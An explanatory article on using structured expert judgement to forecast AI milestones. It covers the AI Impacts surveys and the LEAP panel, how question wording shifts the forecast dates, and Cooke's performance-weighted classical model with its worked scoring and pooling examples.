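# Structured expert judgement for forecasting AI milestones, and how far expert panels represent the field

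## What expert panels are asked about AI milestones

Structured expert judgement is a family of methods for turning experts' opinions into probabilities by a fixed, documented procedure that an outsider can check. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on something nobody can measure yet, such as the chance that a dam fails or a volcano erupts within ten years. The analyst recruits experts, asks each for probabilities in a set format, and combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance.

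An AI milestone is a stated level of AI performance or effect, such as a machine that folds laundry or machines that can do every job. People want to forecast when a milestone will be reached, or how likely it is by some date. The larger milestones have no past cases to count, so people ask experts. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are forecasters whom organisers picked for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions.

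### Two aims, two panels

Someone may consult a panel to get the most accurate forecast available or to learn what a field believes. People often conflate these two aims, though they can require different panels.

METR, a research organisation, rates AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given rate of success. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its participants when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

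Suppose the superforecasters' date of 2028 turns out to be right and the LEAP experts' date of 2030 wrong. A ministry that needed to know when to have new rules ready would have done better to consult the superforecasters instead of the experts. A journalist reporting when AI experts expect the milestone would still have been right to print 2030, assuming that LEAP's experts resemble the rest of their field, which is a separate question. She needed a representative sample that counted each expert once, whatever their forecasting record. Excluding the weakest forecasters may well improve a forecast, but it makes a poll of expert opinion unrepresentative.

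The AI Impacts surveys are polls. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They still treat the answers as one piece of evidence about the future. That is reasonable, but a survey can faithfully record what researchers think even if their predictions are wrong.

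### Quantiles, and two ways of asking for them

An expert who answers "2045" leaves out how uncertain she is, because she might mean "2045, give or take two years" or "some time this century". Analysts therefore ask for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a forecaster puts a stated share of her probability. If her 10% quantile for a milestone is 2032, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it arrives by then. Her 50% quantile, or median, is the year by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

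*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports three median answers from the 2016 survey for the full automation of labour: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The gap between the 50% and 90% answers is twice the gap between the 10% and 50% answers, and a single date would not have shown this long tail.

Quantiles are points on the cumulative distribution F(t), a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. Analysts commonly ask for these points in two ways. They either give experts a probability and ask for the year (a fixed-probability question, such as "by what year is the chance 50%?") or give them a year and ask for the probability (a fixed-year question, such as "what is the chance by 2040?"). AI Impacts uses both. In 2023, half of its respondents gave the number of years until they thought the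 chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered in the same format throughout the survey. If an expert had a settled curve in mind, the format would make no difference, because both sets of answers would lie on that curve.

Getting from hundreds of such triplets to one headline date takes two more steps, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out: fit a continuous distribution to each response, then aggregate the distributions. Both steps involve judgement calls. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to every respondent's three points. The gamma is a flexible, right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, so it will usually pass near three given points without hitting all of them. They then averaged the curves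 at every year,

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and read off the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. This is equal weighting: each respondent's distribution counts the same, whatever his or her record as a forecaster.

The resulting date is the median of an averaged curve, which is different from the median respondent's answer. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for full automation was 100 years, which would put the 50% date in 2116, but Grace and colleagues cite an aggregate date of 2136 for the same survey. Both dates could be called the respondents' median forecast. Some of the twenty-year difference may come from pooling the two question formats, and some from averaging curves that have long tails.

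### When a question can be settled

A question is resolvable if people who disagreed about the forecast can later agree on the outcome. This requires a stated threshold, a deadline, and a source or judge everyone accepted in advance.

LEAP's questions about METR's benchmark meet this standard. In the same wave, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone could see on METR's page that most of the rise the panel had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

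The big milestones in the AI Impacts surveys are much harder to settle. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Nobody can look up what a laboratory could have built had it chosen to, and a sceptic can dispute that machines do "every task" by pointing to a single exception. The questions are usable in a poll, because respondents can grasp the general idea, but they are close to useless for testing who forecasts well, and nobody will be able to score the answers for decades in any case.

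LEAP tried a way round this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. No benchmark covers all that. So panelists forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's own panelists will agree that such a system exists. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution: the judge is a group of people, and the outcome is whatever the group decides. (Even here definitions slip. A footnote in the institute's post describes the AGI question in other terms, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 90th percentile and the top are not the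 same bar.)

The device makes the question answerable, but it means panelists are forecasting an opinion. An earlier LEAP result shows how easily a reader can lose track of this. One question concerned a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, and the panel's report at first presented the answer as a plain probability of 23%. Critics, including a forum user called titotal, objected. According to the corrected wording, recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

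One panelist might answer 23% because she gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance and expects everyone to recognise it if it comes. Another might give the same answer because she thinks the scenario has almost no chance but expects about a quarter of her colleagues to announce it anyway. The average answer doesn't show which of these beliefs panelists held.

### How far wording moves the date

AI Impacts has always included two versions of its largest question, which amounts to an almost accidental test of wording. One version is about HLMI, machines that can do every *task*. The other is about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time.

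In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gaps in earlier surveys were of similar size or larger. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know the cause, though they point to differences between the two blocks of questions. Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the question on full automation, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the very last to be automated and date that too. Thinking about the last human jobs probably made them less likely to give a date as early as 2047. The assumption about disruption should make the HLMI date a little earlier, but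 it seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap unless respondents think a civilisational setback very likely.

There is no good way to decide whether the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the later date for full automation is the field's opinion. Quoting only the earlier date, as is usual, makes the results look more precise than they are. Grace (2022) acknowledged this when she reported the previous round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describing her HLMI headline as "biasedly" leaving out the full-automation answers.

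Question format also affects the forecasts. Among 2023 respondents who got fixed-probability questions, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040), compared with 34 years (2057) among those who got fixed-year questions. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. The fixed-year format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not limited to the 2023 sample.

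Sampling error cannot account for a gap like that. It is the chance variation that comes from hearing some members of a group and not others, and it shrinks as the number of respondents grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 40 years and 850 people answer each version, the standard error of a plain average is 40/√850, or about 1.4 years. With four times as many respondents, it falls to 0.7. A wording effect pushes everyone who reads the same words in the same direction, so a larger sample only measures the shifted answer more precisely. The margin of error around a survey date therefore covers only sampling error. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that the confidence band for 2023 in their chart is narrower than the one for 2022 because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, not because respondents'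 views had converged.

The gap probably arises because most researchers have no settled forecast in mind and work out an answer on the spot from the numbers in the question. Another result in the same survey fits this explanation. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation.

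Wording does not always make such a difference, and it seems to matter most for dates decades away. In 2023, AI Impacts put three differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to different respondents, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%. The share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance varied modestly, from 41% to 51%.

All this affects the forecast dates themselves more than the trend between surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds, and a constant bias drops out of a comparison between years. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the gap between the two formats. But even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates forecast HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the pooled 2022 forecast.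 It is fair to conclude that researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but 2047 is a much less reliable estimate of when they expect it.

### The headline medians, and the chance of "never"

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports its main forecasts as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098. About a tenth of the invited researchers responded.

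| Survey fielded | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, full automation of labour | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | Portfolio |

(Portfolio and Grace's 2022 post both give 2059 for the 2022 HLMI date, one year earlier than the journal article.) The gap has narrowed but remains, and the researchers who ran the survey still cannot fully explain it. The newest row is older than its publication date suggests, because its respondents answered before 2025.

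In the LEAP wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

The AI Impacts survey is older than LEAP's and asks about a harder milestone, yet its date is earlier, 2042 against 2050. Its milestone, HLMI, covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a human. Part of the explanation may be that HLMI only has to be feasible, whereas LEAP requires a product on the market and a majority of panelists to agree that it qualifies. But the panels, questions and aggregation methods also differ, so the eight-year gap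 does not show that the two groups disagree about the same event.

There is also a trap in the LEAP figure itself. "Median 2050" sounds like even odds of AGI by 2050. It is not, because the 2050 applies only to the futures in which agreement comes before 2100 at all, and those make up 80% of the total. To get the plain chance by some year, multiply:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, given that it happens before 2100).

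The unconditional chance of AGI is therefore 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, and 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, which a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points puts at about 2057. Dropping the condition makes the panel's median forecast look about seven years earlier than it was. The remaining 20% covers futures in which AGI never comes, comes after 2100, or comes without the panelists being able to agree that it has.

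Even the 40% is only approximate, because 80% and 50% are medians of separate sets of answers, and their product may differ from the median of each person's product. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, given that, a 20% chance of it by 2050. Ben says 80% and 50%. Chloe says 30% and 90%, because she thinks AGI will come soon or not at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 19%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%. The second method is the correct one, but it requires the individual responses, not just the published medians.

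The AI Impacts dates have no such explicit treatment of "never". A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives has no true answer when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, so she must invent a year or skip the question. The fitted curves then imply eventual arrival for every respondent, because a gamma distribution always rises towards 100%. If someone's probability levels off at 45%, the fitted curve still crosses 50% in some year, and that curve goes into the average.

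## How calibration-weighted elicitation works

AI Impacts gives every respondent equal weight when it averages their curves. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a method that also takes an average but weights each expert by their performance on a test. Risk analysts call it the classical model because it draws on classical statistical testing.

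The experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions are about the unknown quantities the study was set up to estimate. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. The better an expert's probabilities fit the seed answers, the more weight her forecasts get on the target questions.

Cooke uses seed questions mainly for "empirical control", meaning that somebody can check the judgements against data. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, list it with accountability, neutrality and fairness as conditions that expert judgement must meet to count as scientific data. People turn to experts when they have no data on the target, so committees usually point to their members' credentials instead, or let experts rate each other. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which such peer ratings correlated with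 years of experience and publications but not with performance.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method's aim as "rational consensus", in which everyone commits in advance to the rule for combining the answers, whatever the result. The experts don't have to agree on the answers themselves. Hanea and Nane also acknowledge that the method assumes performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the target questions.

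### Recruiting the panel and asking the questions

Colson and Cooke's worked case is a study of what ship-borne invasive species cost the Great Lakes region. The researchers found nine experts through the scientific literature and recommendations from senior colleagues. The experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch and spending on sport fishing. They also answered 41 target questions about the same quantities in 2025 and about what those quantities would have been if the species had never arrived, which nobody will ever be able to observe.

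That is a fairly typical size. Studies on a modest budget use about ten seeds and at least four experts, preferably six. Hanea and Nane prefer 15 or more seeds when the experts can give a full day. They also urge a dry run, in which one or two specialists check the questions for ambiguity. Any of these specialists who helped write the seeds cannot then sit on the panel.

Cooke originally had the analyst interview each expert alone and face to face, after the expert had practised stating uncertainty. Many analysts now use workshops or video calls. If the answers to the seed questions already exist, Hanea and Nane want the facilitator present, in person or by video, while the expert answers. General-knowledge questions make poor seeds because experts do no better on them than anyone else. For AI, a seed might be the best score on a particular benchmark three months from now.

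The expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every seed and target. These are fixed-probability questions, and experts without statistical training make predictable mistakes with them. For example, an expert asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased may give a best guess of one and a 5% quantile of zero. Read literally, that means a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. The analyst has to catch such answers and discuss them with the expert.

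### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the range of possible answers into four bins. If they reflect her beliefs, she expects 5% of true answers to fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between the median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above. Cooke therefore treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that the true answers fall into the four bins independently, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst then tests this hypothesis against the seeds, as one would test whether a die is fair.

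Colson and Cooke introduce the idea with a cruder test that counts only how often the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range. She should expect one miss in ten seed questions. If her probabilities are right, she still has a 7% chance of three or more misses, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. The lower the chance, the less plausible it is that her misses were bad luck.

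The full test uses all four bins, so it also picks up an expert whose errors all lean one way. Let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be the shares of true answers that fell into each bin. The analyst measures the mismatch between s and p by their relative information,

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where an empty bin contributes nothing. The sum is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones and grows as they part. With N seeds, the test statistic is 2N·I(s; p). If the expert's hypothesis is true and N is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one). The calibration score, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy, is the chance that a chi-square variable is at least as large as the statistic:

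C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s; p)).

It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Two hypothetical experts, A and B, have each answered ten seed questions about AI progress. The analyst has worded the questions so that a higher answer means faster progress. B expects slow progress, and the true answers repeatedly exceed his estimates.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2N·I(s; p) | Calibration score |
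|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

For A, the relative information is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that 83% of the time. For B, the sum is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.62. It is high mainly because four of the ten answers fell above his 95% quantile, when the expected number was 0.5. His statistic is 12.4, and an expert whose probabilities were right would do that badly only about six times in a thousand.

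A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect score of 1 would require half an answer in some bins. Reaching 1 takes at least 20 seeds. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of her medians, scores only 0.55, because ranges that never miss are probably too wide.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical 90% ranges on every seed. One scores 0.83. The other scores only 0.39 because her medians exactly match the true values on four questions, and the counting rule puts those answers in the lower bin. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few seeds. A common rule of thumb calls for five expected answers in each bin, but here the expected number in each outer bin is half an answer. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert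 Judgment*, concedes that ten seeds can show only large differences between experts, but argues that most panels contain such differences.

B's score is fragile in the same way. If one of the four answers above his 95% quantile had been slightly below it, his score would have been 0.036, six times higher.

A more serious worry for a subject like AI is the assumption that answers fall into the bins independently. Suppose B thinks that the overall pace of research drives all ten seeds. If research speeds up, all ten answers come in high together, and his four misses are closer to one piece of bad luck than to four. Cooke replies that independence is what the user wants in an expert's forecasts, even if the expert believes the answers are related. The user wants an expert who would not need to widen her later ranges after seeing the first few answers. That seems fair when the seeds are varied,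 but when they all follow one trend, a score of 0.006 overstates the evidence against B.

### The informativeness score

An expert who gave the same very wide ranges for every question could score well on calibration, as long as the true values fell between their quantiles at the right frequencies. Those answers would carry little information, so the analyst also scores how concentrated each expert's distributions are.

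Concentrated compared with what? For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest quantiles that anyone on the panel gave, L and U, stretching the interval if necessary to include the true answer where it is known. She then extends it at both ends, usually by 10% of its length:

L* = L − 0.1(U − L), U* = U + 0.1(U − L).

A flat distribution over this range serves as the background. (If the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst makes the background flat on a logarithmic scale.) Each expert's own distribution spreads 5% of the probability evenly from L* to her 5% quantile, 45% from there to her median, 45% from the median to her 95% quantile, and the last 5% up to U*. This adds as little as possible to what she actually said. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that her four bins take up, her informativeness on that question is

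0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

Her overall score is the average over the seeds.

Hanea and Nane give examples using percentages, with a background range of 0 to 100. An expert who gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Halving the width, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.14. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though this 90% range is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, because the expert puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. The score measures how far a distribution is from flat, so a wide range can score as high as a narrow one.

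Unlike calibration, an expert's informativeness score depends on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an extremely high upper estimate, the background range widens and everyone else looks more informative. The true answer has almost no effect on the score, so an expert can raise it by moving her quantiles closer together, though this usually lowers her calibration score.

### From scores to weights

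The weight of expert e, before scaling so that the weights sum to one, is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off α:

w(e) = C(e) × Inf(e) if C(e) ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose A has an informativeness score of 0.8 and B, who is more confident, has 1.8. Multiplying calibration by informativeness gives A 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B 0.006 × 1.8 = 0.011, so A gets 98% of the weight.

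Cooke wants calibration to dominate like this. Within a panel, informativeness usually varies by a factor of less than three and calibration by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding certain. B would need an informativeness of about 110 to match A, but the highest that Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in the older studies was 3.81.

In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and the lowest-scoring of the nine experts gave the most concentrated distributions. Two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. Their weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight combination. The comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the researchers used the same 13 seed questions to set the weights and to score the result.

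The theory requires a cut-off, α, but doesn't fix its value, and Cooke describes three ways to choose it. An analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, which would exclude B, or set α low enough to keep everyone in. She can also optimise by trying each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scoring each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and informativeness. Optimising often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke reviewed, it gave one expert all the weight.

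This tends to upset the people left out, and Cooke's camp insists that they still matter. Their answers help set the background range, and their reasoning goes into the record. Hanea and Nane point to a study of melting ice sheets in which two experts carried all the weight. When the analysts removed a third expert, whose weight was zero, from the panel entirely, the combination's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. (It is a little unsettling that the score can hang on somebody whose forecasts do not count.)

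In another version, weights differ by question. The analyst keeps each expert's calibration score but uses the expert's informativeness on that particular question, so an expert who knows little about it can lower her own weight on it by giving a wider range.

### Rewarding honesty, and rewarding quality

Cooke bases the weights on experts' scores rather than searching by computer for the weights that make the combination perform best on the seeds. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical note on his website, gives two reasons. On real data, weights found by such a search bear little relation to how well each expert did, and experts who understood the system could slant their answers to influence the result.

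Cooke wants the weights to follow a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an expert gets her highest expected score only by stating her true beliefs. He uses a cut-off to achieve this. With enough seeds, an expert who shifts her quantiles away from her beliefs will almost certainly fall below any positive cut-off and lose all her weight, while an expert whose stated probabilities are right will probably stay above it. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the number of seeds grows large, and ten seeds are too few for that. It also covers only expected scores, so an expert who cares more about the headline date than about her score can still slant her target answers.

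Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score used by weather forecasters, are old and common. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Cooke thinks such rules are wrong for weighting experts because they score one question at a time. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

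Nane and Cooke (2024) give a sharper example in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, spread evenly over ten values from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of her 5% days, 15% of her 15% days, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days he puts below 50% and 99% of the days he puts above it. His probabilities are badly off, yet his average Brier score is better than hers, at 0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better (this version of the score doubles the squared gap between forecast and outcome).

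Nane and Cooke count this against the Brier score, but whether it is a flaw depends on who is using the forecasts. The second forecaster knows far more about the weather but is much worse at expressing that knowledge as probabilities. A farmer who covers the hay whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and on 75% with the first. An insurer who priced rain cover using the second forecaster's probabilities would charge for a 45% risk on days when the real risk was 1%.

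The classical model is designed for users like the insurer, who takes stated probabilities at face value. The analyst weights each expert's answers but never adjusts them. Expert B may be in the second forecaster's position. If his forecasts are consistently too slow by about the same amount, correcting them could make his knowledge usable, but the classical model has no step for that. Cooke does not claim to have derived the design from first principles, and compares it to a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws without following from them.

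### A combined date for a milestone

Once the analyst has the weights, she takes a weighted sum of the experts' distributions for each target question:

F(t) = w_A F_A(t) + w_B F_B(t).

This is the averaging formula that AI Impacts uses, except that each expert's weight depends on their measured performance instead of being fixed at 1/n. Statisticians call it a linear pool.

Suppose expert A puts the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for an AI milestone at 2031, 2041 and 2061, and expert B puts them at 2051, 2061 and 2071. The panel's answers run from 2031 to 2071. Extending that range by 10% at each end gives a background range of 2027 to 2075.

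| Forecast | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2031 | 2041 | 2061 | 50% |
| Expert B | 2051 | 2061 | 2071 | 3% |
| Distributions averaged, weights 98% and 2% | 2031 | 2041 | 2063 | 49% |
| Distributions averaged, equal weights | 2032 | 2054 | 2070 | 26% |
| Quantiles averaged, equal weights | 2041 | 2051 | 2066 | 5% |

The performance-weighted forecast is A's with a slightly longer tail, while equal weights move the median 13 years later and widen the 90% range from about 32 years to 38. Letting the weights vary by question would change almost nothing, because A would still get more than 98% of the weight even though A's informativeness on this question is 0.27 and B's is 0.55.

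If accuracy on the ten seed questions indicates accuracy on this milestone, the performance-weighted row is a better forecast than the equal-weighted one. But it is useless as a poll of the panel because it gives B almost no weight.

The method needs a finite background range, so every curve in the example reaches 100% in 2075. A finite range does no harm for fish catches, but for an AI milestone it rules out any date after 2075, as well as the milestone never being reached. The curves fitted to the AI Impacts answers also rule out "never".

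### Averaging distributions and averaging dates

For the last row of the table, the analyst takes a shortcut and averages the experts' dates instead of their curves, first the two 5% quantiles, then the two medians, then the two 95% quantiles. This is simple, but it can give a different result. A gives a 50% chance by 2041 and B gives 3%. Averaging those probabilities gives 26%, whereas averaging the experts' quantiles gives a 5% chance by that year.

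Averaging quantiles can also give a period more probability than either expert did. In the last row, the chance of the milestone arriving between 2041 and 2051 is 45%, though A put it at 23% and B at 2%. Averaging the distributions keeps two humps, one for each expert, while averaging the quantiles produces a single hump in the gap between them.

Forecasters sometimes call these vertical and horizontal averaging. On a graph of the cumulative curves, the linear pool takes the midpoint between the curves at each date, and quantile averaging takes the midpoint at each level of probability. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves what this does to the spread. If two experts have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the equal-weight linear pool has variance

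(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4.

The second term measures the experts' disagreement. In the example, the means are 2044 and 2060.5, so this term contributes about 68 of the total variance of 155. Quantile averaging has no such term, and its variance can never exceed the first term. If all of B's dates were a century later, the 90% range from averaged quantiles would still be 25 years wide, the average of A's 30 years and B's 20, even though the two experts' ranges would no longer overlap.

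There is still a respectable case for averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, tested both methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economists, and averaging quantiles did better. They show that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a smaller variance. That helps when the linear pool is too wide, which Yu, Taylor and Meng describe as a known fault in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. If every expert is already well calibrated, the linear pool adds their disagreement to their individual uncertainty, making the combined forecast less certain than it should be.

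However, roughly three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke's 49 studies since 2006 were poorly calibrated, with calibration scores below 0.05. Averaging each panel's quantiles produced a combined forecast that also scored below 0.05 in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with two for averaging distributions with equal weights and three for performance weighting. When distributions were averaged, disagreement between overconfident experts widened the combined range, which compensated for their individual ranges being too narrow.

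So the choice depends on how overconfident the experts are and why they disagree. Two economists forecasting next year's inflation mostly look at the same figures, and the midpoint between their forecasts is often a good guess. People who differ by decades over an AI milestone often have different theories of how AI will develop. If one theory is right, the true date is likely to be near one expert's dates and far from the other's, and an average that puts most of its probability between them will probably miss it. The linear pool therefore looks like the safer default for milestone dates.

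Two other rules appear in this literature. Geometric pooling multiplies the experts' densities together, takes the nth root and rescales, which concentrates the forecast where the experts overlap. One expert who gives a period almost no chance can therefore pull the panel's probability for it close to zero. In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, Hora, Fransen, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) propose taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each date, so that a single extreme forecaster cannot skew the result. They find that the median gives better calibration than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but Colson and Cooke note that the mean does better when they are not.

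The choice between quantile averaging and linear pooling matters much less when one expert holds nearly all the weight. With 98% of the weight on expert A, averaging the quantiles gives 2031, 2041 and 2061, each within two years of the corresponding quantile from the linear pool.

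## Whether weighting experts by performance improves forecasts

Giving one expert 98% of the weight makes sense only if her lead on ten seed questions predicts a lead on other questions. If the lead was luck, a plain average would probably do better. Cooke and his co-authors have tested this on real panels, and they publish the experts' answers so their critics can run their own tests.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses the main dataset, which covers 49 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and 2018. In these studies, 530 experts, each on only one panel, answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 on calibration, but most panels had one or two members who passed that threshold. In the 33 studies completed by March 2015, the best calibration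 score on a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst.

### Testing the weights on other seeds

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of those 33 studies when scored on the same seeds that set the weights, as in the Great Lakes study. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but analysts seldom learn the answers, so they use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seeds and scoring the result on the rest.

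Colson and Cooke (2017) describe the procedure in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. In a study with ten seeds, they set the weights using eight, then score the performance-weighted and equal-weight combinations on the other two. They repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing eight seeds from ten and average each combination's scores. The score is the product of calibration and informativeness, as it is for individual experts. They divide the average score of the performance-weighted combination by that of the equal-weight one, and a ratio above 1 favours performance weighting.

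The 80% split is a compromise. With fewer training seeds, the weights vary widely and stop resembling those in the full study. With fewer test seeds, the scoring becomes very crude, and two is already a small number. When both answers fall inside the combination's 90% range, the calibration score is 0.94 if they are on opposite sides of its median and 0.36 if they are on the same side, although a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see these two results equally often.

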